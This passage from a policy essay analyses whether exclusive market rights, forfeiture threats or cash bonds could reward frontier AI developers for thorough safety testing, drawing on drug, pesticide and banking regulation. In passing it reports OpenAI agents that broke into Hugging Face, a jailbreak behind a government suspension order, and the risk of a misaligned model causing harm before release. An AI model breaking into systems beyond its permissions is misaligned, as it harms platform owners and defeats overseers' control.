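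The Act, often counted as a success for exclusivity, combined it with a tax credit and research grants from the beginning. The tax credit originally covered half the cost of the clinical trials and has covered a quarter since 2018. The FDA approved only around ten drugs for rare diseases in the decade before the Act and has approved hundreds since, but the same drugs could benefit from all three incentives, so it isn't possible to tell from the increase how much exclusivity contributed. Some newer drugs also qualify for a voucher for faster FDA review of a later product, and companies sell these vouchers for more than $100 million.

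The tax credit and the exclusivity may influence different decisions. The credit lowers the cost of a trial even if the drug fails. Exclusivity pays only if the FDA approves the drug and patients buy it, so it should matter most to a company that is already fairly confident of success. A developer deciding whether to run a speculative safety test may care more about a credit than about exclusivity. Researchers might eventually be able to use the 2018 cut to the credit to separate the two effects, but trials take years and much else changed over the same period.

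Colchicine shows how exclusivity for testing can go wrong. This gout remedy is so old that American companies sold it for decades without FDA approval. In 2006 the FDA began a campaign to bring unapproved drugs into its approval system. URL Pharma ran trials and won approval for its version in 2009, with three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks and seven for a rare inherited fever. The trials were of some use because they showed that a low dose worked about as well against gout attacks as the higher dose doctors had traditionally given, with fewer side effects.

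The price then rose from about 9 cents a tablet to nearly $5, though other companies had sold the drug for generations before URL Pharma tested it. The law did not link the price to the cost of the trials. In 2010 the FDA ordered companies to stop selling the unapproved versions, which removed the cheap alternatives.

Exclusivity alone would not have removed the old versions from the market. It stopped the FDA from approving new copies, but the old versions disappeared because they were unapproved. A government that introduced an approval requirement for AI and a reward for testing at the same time would risk a similar result. The new rules could remove competing products that people were already using, to the benefit of the first developer to get approval.

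### Making the copier pay for pesticide tests

American pesticide law takes a different approach to companies that rely on other people's tests. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA), a manufacturer has to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. The manufacturer's application includes studies on topics such as the pesticide's toxicity and what happens to it in soil and water.

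When the EPA first registers a pesticide with a new active ingredient, the company gets ten years of exclusive use of the data supporting the registration, so rivals need its permission to rely on those studies. A rival can still apply with its own studies, although a patent on the ingredient may keep its product off the market.

When exclusive use ends, other companies may rely on a study if they offer to pay the company that submitted it. Fifteen years after the study was submitted, anyone can use it for free. If the two sides can't agree on a price within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. The EPA doesn't delay the newcomer's registration during the dispute, so the original company can't use it to keep a competitor off the market.

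A newcomer loses its registration if it refuses to take part in the arbitration or to pay the award, and the original company loses its right to payment if it refuses to take part.

FIFRA doesn't tell arbitrators how to set the price. The simplest method is to split the cost of the studies. Suppose a company has spent $12 million on tests and two newcomers want to rely on them. If all three pay equally, each newcomer owes $4 million, and the original company gets back $8 million. The original company may argue that it is owed more because its data let the newcomers enter the market years earlier than they could have alone. Splitting the cost removes the incentive to free-ride without making testing profitable, while paying for earlier entry can let the original company profit from its data.

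FIFRA's ten-year exclusive period restricts competitors heavily, but some studies never receive it. If the EPA asks for new data to keep an existing pesticide on the market, the company that produces the data has only a right to payment. Rivals can keep selling the pesticide as long as they contribute to the cost.

It also avoids the problem of hidden use that Arbel's patents on safety methods would face, because a pesticide company seeking approval has to tell the EPA whose data it is relying on. If the company doesn't pay the data's owner, the EPA can cancel the registration.

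Data compensation could suit the few AI safety studies whose results apply to more than one model. The large laboratory trial on biological risk that Anthropic supported is a plausible example, because a careful measurement of how much a model helps novices would be relevant to any model of similar ability. A regulator that let several developers cite the trial could make them share its cost. Most red-teaming results, though, concern the weaknesses of one model, so no other developer would want to buy them.

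### What frontier AI has and lacks

These schemes all depend on a requirement that products be approved before sale, which the United States lacks for AI models. They also depend on a product that officials can define. For drugs, that definition is narrower than comparisons with AI sometimes suggest. Exclusivity blocks copies of a molecule, but other companies can still sell a "me-too" drug, a different molecule that treats the same disease in the same way.

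Such competition is common. By Syed's count, about 30% of the new drugs the FDA approved between 1990 and 2023 were primary products rather than variations on existing ones. The FDA rated just over half of these as standard, which he takes to mean that they at least partly duplicated available treatments. Drug exclusivity can still be very profitable.

A competing AI model that another company built independently is much more like a me-too drug than a generic. A right with the same scope as drug exclusivity would therefore add little to the protection developers already get from secrecy. A bar on all similar models would go well beyond what American law gives the makers of medicines or pesticides, so the returns in the table above can't show what it would be worth or what harm it would do.

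Frontier AI comes closer on the third feature, a test that the regulator can specify in advance. The FDA sets out the work in a written request, and the company earns its reward by doing that work properly. An AI regulator could write a similar request listing the capabilities to test, the minimum effort to spend on drawing them out, and the access to give outside evaluators. But it would be less sure than the FDA that the work answered the right question, because researchers have long experience of running clinical trials, while the methods for testing frontier models are new and have to change as the models do.

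The last feature is years of sales, which is where AI differs most. Six more months of protection are valuable for a drug because people still want it after a decade or more. A frontier model can earn a lot of money quickly, but newer models overtake it within about a year. US rules for paediatric exclusivity give a company up to 180 days to answer the FDA's written request, and give the FDA up to 180 days to judge the reports. On the same timetable, these two steps could take up most of a frontier model's commercial life, not counting the time needed for the tests themselves.

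## How large the reward would have to be

An exclusive right over a frontier model loses value quickly. The shortest term that would make extra testing worthwhile for a developer depends much more on how long the testing takes than on what it costs.

### The condition for joining

A developer that joins the scheme pays C for the testing itself, which covers staff, computing power and outside evaluators. It also releases its model d months later than it would have done and loses profit of L for each of those months. In return it has a chance s of earning a right that brings in extra profit of G a month for T months. Joining pays, on average, if

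s × G × T ≥ C + d × L

and the shortest term that will do is therefore T = (C + d × L) / (s × G).

In a hypothetical example, testing costs $50 million and delays release by one month, which costs another $200 million, for a total of $250 million. The right would bring in $250 million a month, but the developer has only an 80% chance of earning it, so the expected income is $200 million a month. The right therefore has to last at least 250 / 200 = 1.25 months to cover the cost of testing and delay. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

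| Change to the example | Shortest term (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25 |
| Testing is free | 1.0 |
| Test bill doubles to $100 million | 1.5 |
| Testing causes no delay | 0.25 |
| Delay doubles to two months | 2.25 |
| Cost of a month's delay doubles to $400 million | 2.25 |
| Chance of earning the right halves to 40% | 2.5 |
| Extra profit halves to $125 million a month | 2.5 |

Delay makes up four-fifths of the developer's cost. If the testing took no time, about a week of exclusivity would pay for it.

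The chance of success could easily be below 80%. The regulator might reject the work, or the tests might reveal a danger that keeps the model off the market. OpenAI held back a new model in September 2026 after it did badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A rival might also finish first. If three equally good developers compete for one right, each has a one-in-three chance of winning it, and the shortest term rises to three months.

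The condition compares joining with business as usual. But if a rival could win the right and shut the developer out of the market, staying out is also risky. The developer might then join in return for a shorter term than the formula gives.

### The test bill

In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024), a policy analyst at the Center for AI Policy, estimates that a high-quality set of pre-release evaluations costs about $235,000. That is 0.12% of the estimated $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini. She concludes that testing is too cheap to slow innovation. She calls this back-of-the-napkin maths, but thinks the conclusion would hold even if her estimate were far off.

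More recent figures suggest that thorough testing costs much more. Many tests now have a model do long tasks as an agent, which uses a lot of computing power. One run of a software-engineering benchmark can cost over $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) puts the cost of testing Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark at about $20,000. These are ordinary capability tests. A hundred runs at the higher price would still cost only about $2 million.

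Specialised tests can cost more. The evaluation company EquiStamp received a request for a harder cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Wilson's entire budget would buy information about two to four such flaws.

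Investigating what agents have done is also expensive. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits and that the work took six days instead of the planned two. Because METR was investigating an incident, its spending is only a rough guide to the cost of testing before release.

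The hypothetical $50 million still looks generous beside the actual and proposed budgets of public evaluators, which would pay for work on many models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's evaluation body, has an operating budget of $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version of the center at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

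Salaries would also add little to the cost of testing. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, describes typical assessments as the work of three to ten experts. At an assumed $1 million a year each, ten experts would cost less than $1 million a month.

The same essay shows how the bill could reach billions of dollars. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand well-funded groups could get dangerous help from its model. If a fraction p of such groups could get that help, the chance that n independent groups would all fail is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. With p at one in a thousand, the developer would need about 3,000 groups to try and fail, which would cost $3 billion at $1 million per group.

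At that cost, the shortest term in the example would be 16 months. Automated red-teaming might reduce the cost, although running one program 3,000 times is a poor substitute for testing by 3,000 independent teams. Testing on this scale would go far beyond current practice.

Developers' spending on safety is hard to establish. Anthropic's draft prospectus for its stock-market listing did not disclose its safety spending, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company has said that safety took 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. It spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and some of that went on serving customers. If that week was typical, safety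 research used at most about $540 million of computing in six months, and testing would be only part of that.

### The price of a month

Wilson is probably right that most current testing costs little compared with training, but her comparison leaves out the cost of delay. If testing cost her figure of $235,000 instead of the hypothetical $50 million, the developer would still lose $200 million to delay, so it would still need a right lasting one month.

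No published figure shows how much a month's delay costs a frontier developer, but Anthropic's revenue gives some idea of the scale. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. The hypothetical $200 million is around 3.5% of that monthly figure.

During a delay, the developer can keep selling its older models, so it loses only the extra sales the new one would have brought. Those sales could be large. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

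Despite its revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. But losing a sale may still cost the company almost the full price, unless it can put idle chips to other work, because it has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not customers use it.

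There is some evidence that falling behind rivals slows a developer's revenue growth. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth dropped from 145% to about 45% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi links this drop to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. He also mentions customers' problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown came from weaker models.

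The length of the delay is equally uncertain. If testing took six weeks, the shortest term in the example would be 1.75 months. Outside testers often get much less than six weeks. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now had days rather than weeks to study a model before release. Testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames these conditions on testing being voluntary, since testers have to stay on good terms with the companies. If he is right, short testing periods are evidence that developers are reluctant to give up time, not evidence of how long good testing takes.

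Developers could reduce the delay without testing less by giving outsiders better access and starting tests before training ends. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, wants earlier testing anyway, because a misaligned model could do harm before its release. The finished model would still need testing. But cutting the delay to two weeks would reduce the shortest term in the example to about 0.75 months, while halving the test bill would reduce it only to 1.125 months.

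### Seven weeks at the top

The formula assumes that the right earns its full monthly profit from release until the end of the term, but frontier models rarely stay ahead that long.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year before that, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

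The count includes successive models from the same company. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks after GPT-5.4 Pro. The newer model scored about three points higher in Epoch AI's table, a gap smaller than the uncertainty around either score. Seven weeks is therefore a better guide to how soon a slightly better model appears than to how long a company stays ahead.

In the example of developers A and B, A's right earns nothing in the first month after A's March release, because B's equal model isn't ready until April. A needs 1.25 months of extra profit after that, so the right has to last until almost ten weeks after release. If a better model arrives after seven weeks and the right doesn't cover it, A will have had the full benefit for only about 0.6 months. Allowing for the 80% chance of success, that is worth about $120 million, less than half of A's $250 million cost.

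Lengthening the term barely helps. Suppose the right still brings in $25 million a month after the better model is released, because some customers would otherwise have bought B's model. Open-weight models catch up after about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, and that removes most of the remaining income. The extra 2.4 months would add about $48 million. A would still be well short, and would earn little more from a ten-year term than from a four-month one. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI similarly concluded that companies would find it hard to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

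The right would be worth much more if it also barred models better than A's. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the right covered models up to 8 points better than A's, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier would take about seven months to pass that limit. A could then earn the full $250 million a month from April until open-weight models caught up in July. That is worth $600 million on average, more than twice A's costs.

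This would keep the better models from users. After seven months, the best closed model on sale could be 8 points behind what rivals had ready. Barring every better model for a full year could leave users 14 points behind. The loss would be smaller if A kept improving its own model, but A would have less reason to do so.

Users would also lose the benefit of price competition. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September 2026, after OpenAI made a fivefold cut in July, according to Yeni Şafak. Some of the models kept off the market might also have been safer than A's.

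### Who gains most from a fixed term

Giving every developer the same exclusivity period would overpay the largest, just as a fixed six months overpaid the makers of best-selling drugs. In another hypothetical example, a large and a small developer have the same testing costs, the same one-month delay and the same 80% chance of success, but the small developer has a tenth of the large one's sales.

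| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Test bill | $50 million | $50 million |
| Cost of one month's delay | $200 million | $20 million |
| Extra profit from the right, per month | $250 million | $25 million |
| Shortest term that pays for testing | 1.25 months | 3.5 months |
| Average gain from a 3.5-month term, after costs | $450 million | Nothing |

To get both developers to join, the government has to offer 3.5 months of exclusivity, which gives the large developer $450 million more than it needed to join. If the government offers only 1.25 months, the small developer stays out. Most of the small developer's cost comes from the test bill rather than the delay, so cheaper testing would help it far more.

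In practice, the difference could be large. Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year by the end of October 2026, according to Khaleej Times. At that rate, one per cent of a month's sales is about $68 million, which is more than the hypothetical testing bill.

A fixed term also rewards testing that a developer would have done anyway. If the scheme causes no extra testing or delay, the whole reward is a windfall. Large developers with established testing teams may be the most likely to collect it.

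### Scaling, capping or auctioning the term

A government could set a different term of exclusivity for each developer, as Syed proposes for drug trials. It could check the cost of testing against invoices, but the cost of delay and the value of exclusivity depend on sales that never happened. The developer knows the most about both and would gain by overstating the cost of delay and understating the value of exclusivity.

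Repaying whatever a developer spent would also encourage expensive tests rather than good ones. A fixed allowance for each required test would avoid this, because a developer that did the work properly for less could keep the difference. The regulator would still have to convert the allowance into time. In the example, a $50 million allowance converts to a quarter of a month for the large developer and 2.5 months for the small one.

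A cap would need less information about each company. Suppose the right ended after 3.5 months or once it had brought in $312.5 million of extra profit, whichever came first. The large developer would reach the cap after 1.25 months, while the small one would keep its right for the full term. With an 80% chance of success, both would break even on average.

Nobody can observe extra profit directly, so a regulator would probably have to cap sales of the model instead. A developer close to the cap could move customers to another product or bill them later. Setting the same cap for every developer would also be too generous to those whose testing caused little delay.

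In an auction, the government would specify the tests and give the right to whichever developer would run them in return for the shortest term. The regulator wouldn't have to estimate anyone's costs, but an auction works badly with few bidders of very different sizes. The large developer could win by bidding slightly under 3.5 months, the shortest term the small one could accept, and would keep nearly all of its $450 million. Cash bids for a fixed 3.5-month term would work no better, because the small developer would have nothing to offer. The losers would also get no reward for extra testing.

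Even if the exclusivity term were set so that the reward exactly covered the cost of testing, a developer would have little to lose if the government caught it cheating. The reward may therefore have to exceed the cost of testing by a comfortable margin.

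## What makes the threat of forfeiture work

A developer can collect the reward for safety testing without doing the tests properly, if nobody notices. Forfeiture, the early loss of the exclusive right, can make this not worth the risk, but only if the developer still has a lot to lose.

### The honesty condition

Suppose a developer would save g by cheating on its tests. The regulator detects the cheating with probability p, and then revokes the right with probability q. If the developer would otherwise have earned V from the rest of its term, cheating doesn't pay, on average, when

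p × q × V ≥ g

In the hypothetical example, testing costs a developer $250 million, including a month's delay, and exclusivity brings in an extra $250 million a month. A developer that skipped testing and faked the results would save the $250 million. If p is 0.4 and q is 0.5, it would lose the right one time in five, so V has to be at least $1.25 billion. That takes five months of exclusivity, four times the 1.25 months that would cover the developer's costs.

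This calculation treats a dollar in five months' time as worth a dollar today, which makes little difference. The assumption that the regulator detects cheating immediately matters more. If detection took two months, the developer would keep two months' extra profit even if it then forfeited the right, so the right would have to last seven months.

Mistakes by the regulator also weaken the threat. If an honest developer still has a 5% chance of losing its right, honesty cuts the risk of forfeiture from 20% to 5% rather than to zero, and the right has to last about 6.7 months for the threat to work.

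Small developers need an even longer period of exclusivity. The small developer in the earlier example would save $70 million by cheating but earn only $25 million a month from exclusivity, so with the same p and q, it would need 14 months.

Few frontier models stay valuable for that long. In the example of developers A and B, a right that barred only similar models would earn A about $210 million before better models and open-weight rivals made it worthless. That is less than A would save by cheating, so forfeiture couldn't deter A even if detection and revocation were certain. If the right also barred better models, it would earn about $750 million, and p × q would have to be at least one-third to deter A. The regulator could reach that by catching two cheats in three and revoking the right in half of those cases.

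### Why extra profit can keep a firm honest

Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary markets. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what stops a firm from selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones when buyers can't tell the difference until later. In their model, no court enforces promises, but every customer hears about a firm that cheats and stops buying from it.

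Under perfect competition, even that isn't enough. The price only just covers the cost of making good products, so a firm gives up no profit when its customers leave, and it always cheats. It stays honest only if the price is high enough to make its future sales worth more than one round of cheating. With an interest rate of r per period, the condition is

profit from cheating once < honest profit per period × (1 + r) / r

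At 5% interest, the firm stays honest as long as cheating earns less than 21 times its usual profit per period. The multiple is large because the firm expects to keep selling indefinitely. But a developer with a five-month right has at most five months of extra profit to lose.

Customers in this model also notice and punish all cheating, as if p and q were both 1. Customers of a frontier developer may never learn that its tests were poor, and those who do may not mind if the danger is mostly to other people. A regulator has to punish cheating instead, and is likely to miss some of it.

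### The last months of the term

The threat of forfeiture weakens as the right nears expiry. The table shows the probability of forfeiture needed to deter a developer that would save $250 million by cheating.

| Months left | Extra profit at stake | Chance of forfeiture needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.5 billion | 10% |
| 5 | $1.25 billion | 20% |
| 2.5 | $625 million | 40% |
| 1.25 | $312.5 million | 80% |
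| 1 | $250 million | 100% |
| 0.5 | $125 million | No chance is high enough |

Tests before release are the easiest to enforce, because the developer could still lose the whole term of exclusivity. Later work, such as retesting a model after an update, is harder to enforce because less of the term remains. Duties that cost less stay enforceable for longer. If skipping a retest would save $50 million, a 20% chance of forfeiture is enough to deter it until the final month.

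Klein and Leffler describe an extreme version of this problem. If everyone knows when a firm will stop trading, no price premium can keep it honest in the last period, because it has no later sales to lose. Customers expect this and pay only what poor quality is worth. The firm then has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this, but a statutory right normally has a known expiry date.

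Renewal can help, provided that a developer caught cheating can't get another right. For forfeiture to deter the developer in the example on the last day of its current right, it must still have $1.25 billion of future profit to lose. The chance to earn a new right lasting 7.5 months would be enough. With an 80% chance of success, the new right would bring in $1.5 billion on average, or $1.25 billion after the $250 million cost of earning it. But repeated renewals could keep rivals out for years, and a developer that knew it couldn't renew again would have little left to lose as its final right ran out.

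The government could also take away the developer's licence to operate. Smith suggests that a developer might have to meet requirements throughout training and deployment to keep its licence. In the example, a month without the new model costs $200 million. Losing both the licence and exclusivity would therefore cost $450 million a month, and the threat would work until about 2.8 months, instead of five, before expiry.

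Klein and Leffler's model gives another reason to expect the threat of forfeiture to work. Money a firm can't recover if it loses its customers acts as collateral, and reduces the premium needed to keep the firm honest. A developer that lost its licence could rent out its chips, but couldn't recover what it had spent training a model it was no longer allowed to sell.

However, a regulator may hesitate to use such a harsh penalty. If its willingness to revoke fell from 50% to below about 28%, the threat of losing both the license and exclusivity would deter less than the threat of losing exclusivity alone. Ending exclusivity alone is much easier to defend in public because customers keep the model.

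### Evidence from bank licences

Banks can also lose a valuable licence if they take too much risk. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model a bank that can lend prudently or gamble. The gamble has a lower average return, but the bank earns more if it succeeds. Depositors don't mind, because the government insures them. If the gamble fails, the bank can't repay its depositors and the regulator revokes its licence. The bank lends prudently if

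extra profit from gambling ≤ (1 − θ) × δ × V

where θ is the chance that the gamble succeeds, δ discounts future profits, and V is the total profit the bank expects from prudent lending. This is the honesty condition with p equal to 1 − θ, since only failure exposes the gamble, and q equal to 1, since the regulator closes every failed bank.

Competition makes gambling more attractive to banks. They offer higher interest to win deposits, which reduces their profits and therefore the value of their licences. When competition is strong enough, every bank gambles. Hellmann and colleagues show that a ceiling on deposit rates can stop banks from gambling by protecting their profits.

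They find that limiting the number of banks works less well, which weakens the case for a cap on AI licences. Each remaining bank would have a more valuable licence, but would still want to outbid the others for deposits. A few licensed developers might likewise compete away the profits that were supposed to keep them careful. Even a price ceiling doesn't stop all competition. Under such a ceiling in the 1960s and 1970s, American banks tried to attract depositors with free toasters and new branches.

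In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether competition had reduced the value of bank charters (licences) and led banks to take more risk and hold less capital. In the working-paper version, Keeley (1988) used data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Hellmann and colleagues report that Keeley found a direct relationship between reforms that increased competition, falling licence values and the rise in bank failures in the 1980s.

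Later studies had mixed results. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, lists one that supported Keeley, two whose results depended on the years they covered, and one in which well-capitalised banks didn't behave as the theory predicts.

One difficulty is that nobody can observe the value of a licence directly. Researchers usually compare a bank's market value with its book value, but the market value also includes the benefit of government deposit insurance. Bad loans reduce a bank's market value, so low value and high risk can go together even if the licence has no effect on the bank's behaviour.

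Gan got around some of these problems by studying savings and loan associations in Texas, known as thrifts, which mainly made home loans. In the mid-1980s, falling oil prices and changes in tax law caused the state's property market to collapse and wiped out the thrifts' profits. Thrifts with more valuable future business were less likely to respond by taking more risk, and thrifts in more concentrated markets tended to have more valuable future business. Because the shock came from outside the industry, this is better evidence than a simple correlation, but it concerns firms in a severe crisis.

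Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks between 1986 and 2003. Valuable charters restrained risk strongly in the earlier years but less so later, even though the average charter had become more valuable. They think this fits with rising bank capital and stricter discipline from supervisors and investors. If so, profits matter most where other controls are weak, as they are for frontier AI.

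The banking studies make it plausible that firms with more to lose take fewer risks. They are weaker evidence that forfeiture would improve safety testing. A bank that gambles and loses eventually runs out of money, which is hard to hide, but a developer that skimps on testing may never be caught if it has no accident.

### A cash bond instead of a monopoly

A monopoly is an expensive way to give a developer something to lose. The government could instead ask for a cash deposit, or bond, and keep the money if it caught the developer cheating. In the example, a $1.25 billion bond would deter cheating as well as five months of exclusivity, without keeping rivals out of the market. Tying up the money for five months would cost the developer about $26 million if it could otherwise have earned 5% a year.

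Economists have made much the same argument about wages. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered how a government could pay officials so that they wouldn't take bribes. An official who earns more than they could elsewhere has something to lose. If a bribe is worth $10,000 and the official has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, dismissal has to cost them at least $50,000 to deter them. The government can recover the extra pay by charging an entrance fee for the job.

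A government could charge for an exclusive AI right in the same way. With an 80% chance of success, a five-month right is worth $1 billion on average, or $750 million more than the testing costs. The government could take most of that surplus as an entry fee and still attract the developer. The threat of forfeiture would be just as strong, because a developer that had paid the fee could lose the whole right. Customers would still pay higher prices.

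Critics of the high-wage theory pointed out that an employer could demand a bond instead. But employers rarely ask for explicit bonds up front, as *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?* notes. *Are Efficiency Wages Efficient?* (Dickens, Katz and Lang, 1986) suggests this is because many workers couldn't afford a large bond, and because an employer holding one would be tempted to allege misconduct and keep it.

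Neither reason is decisive for AI. A bond of $1.25 billion is about a week of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The small developer would find its $350 million bond harder to raise, but a bank or insurer might guarantee it for a fee, and would then have its own reason to check the testing. If the regulator would be tempted to keep the money, a court could decide instead whether the developer had cheated. Exclusivity still has an advantage here because a regulator collects no money by revoking it, but the developer's rivals would gain and would probably lobby for revocation.

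Capital requirements work like a bond, because a bank that gambles puts its own money at risk. But Hellmann and colleagues argue that capital is expensive, so holding more of it reduces future profits and makes the licence less valuable. If a bank cares enough about the future, a higher requirement can therefore make it more inclined to gamble. In their model, capital requirements work better combined with a ceiling on deposit rates than alone.

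A bond alone also can't attract volunteers, because no developer would hand over $1.25 billion merely for the chance to get it back. It suits testing that the law already requires. In a voluntary scheme, the government could combine a bond with an exclusive right. A 1.25-month right would cover the developer's testing costs and put $312.5 million at risk, and a bond of about $940 million would bring the total at risk to about $1.25 billion. The right would have to last slightly longer to cover the cost of the bond, but this still looks much better for customers than five months of exclusivity.

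### Whether regulators would revoke

If a regulator always revoked when it found cheating, q would equal 1, and the developer in the example would need only 2.5 months of exclusivity to stay honest. Legislators can raise q by writing the grounds for forfeiture into law.

Under American law, the first generic company to challenge a brand's patent can earn 180 days during which the FDA won't approve later challengers' versions. Since 2003, a company has forfeited this right if, for example, it withdraws its application, takes too long to bring the drug to market, or fails to get tentative approval within 30 months, with some exceptions. The FDA enforces these rules. In 2014 it rescinded tentative approvals it had given Ranbaxy, a large manufacturer with serious quality problems at its factories, and decided that the company had forfeited its exclusivity for a generic version of the antiviral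 Valcyte.

The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio spectrum in the United States, requires many licence holders to build a network by a deadline. A holder that misses the deadline can lose its licence automatically. But holders can ask for more time, and courts can overturn a revocation. When the wireless company NextWave went bankrupt before it had finished paying for its licences, the commission cancelled them. In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law didn't allow the cancellation.

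Most of these rules depend on dates, filings and payments, which are easy to check. An AI law could similarly make forfeiture automatic if a developer missed a test report or shut out an evaluator. But someone would have to judge whether a red-teaming exercise had been half-hearted, and a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would challenge that judgement in court.

The closest AI case is the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees,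 from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer in response.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic made security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

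The order showed that the government can suspend a leading model, but it wasn't a trial of forfeiture as a penalty for poor safety testing. Anthropic had no exclusive right to lose, and no rule specified in advance what testing it had to do to keep its models on sale. Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. It also says that its staff, outside organisations and the American and British governments had spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model's safeguards before launch.

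Anthropic has an interest in presenting events this way, but if its account is right, the order is more like the 5% risk of wrongful revocation than a penalty for cheating. A developer that expects to lose its model no matter how well it tests has less reason to test well.

The suspension was also short. In the example, 18 days without a new model would cost a developer about $120 million, less than half of what it would save by skipping the tests.

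A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October 2026 would make suspensions harder. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent danger of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

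Anthropic's draft would protect careful developers from unexplained orders, but a developer that had tested badly could keep selling its model unless someone showed that the model was an imminent danger. A law on exclusivity could set a much lower bar for forfeiture, because the developer would lose only its exclusive right and the model would stay on sale. The government would need to show only that the developer hadn't done the testing that earned the right.

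## Which tests would earn the right, and who would judge them

A government could grant the exclusive right to a developer that runs specified tests, to one whose model passes them, or to one that makes a convincing case that its model is safe enough. The choice determines what a developer gains or loses by finding a problem in its model.

### Running the tests, passing them or arguing the case

Rewarding a pass gives developers a reason to fix dangerous models, and the public wants safe models rather than test reports. But it also penalises thorough testing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. If it does, light testing would find the capability half the time, and thorough testing nine times in ten. The model would pass the light tests 90% of the time and the thorough ones 82% of the time. If the right is worth $1.25 billion, choosing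 the thorough tests reduces the developer's expected reward by $100 million, and the tests themselves cost more.

If the government instead rewards the testing itself, as the FDA does with paediatric studies, the developer earns the right whatever the tests find. This tempts the developer to run only the required tests, with no more effort than necessary. The regulator can set a minimum level of effort and have an outsider repeat a sample of the tests, but it can't specify everything a determined tester would try.

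Exclusivity over a model too dangerous to release would still be worthless, so the government could let the developer apply the right to a repaired version or to its next model.

A safety case gives the developer more freedom to choose its own tests and explain why they are enough, which suits a field where methods change quickly. METR (2025) reviewed a report close to a safety case, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions leading to catastrophe. METR read drafts and asked for more evidence, and both the report and the review went through several revisions.

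That exchange probably improved the argument, but no exclusive right depended on it. A developer with $1.25 billion at stake would have good reason to pick favourable evidence and keep revising until the reviewer gave in. The reviewer would need to know nearly as much about the model as the developer does.

The best approach is probably to grant the right for doing the tests and, where the government has the power to block a release, to use the safety case to decide whether to allow it. A developer that reported a danger might then have to delay releasing its model, but it would still earn the right.

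### How far to trust the results

A reward for passing also needs tests that give roughly the same result whoever scores them. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

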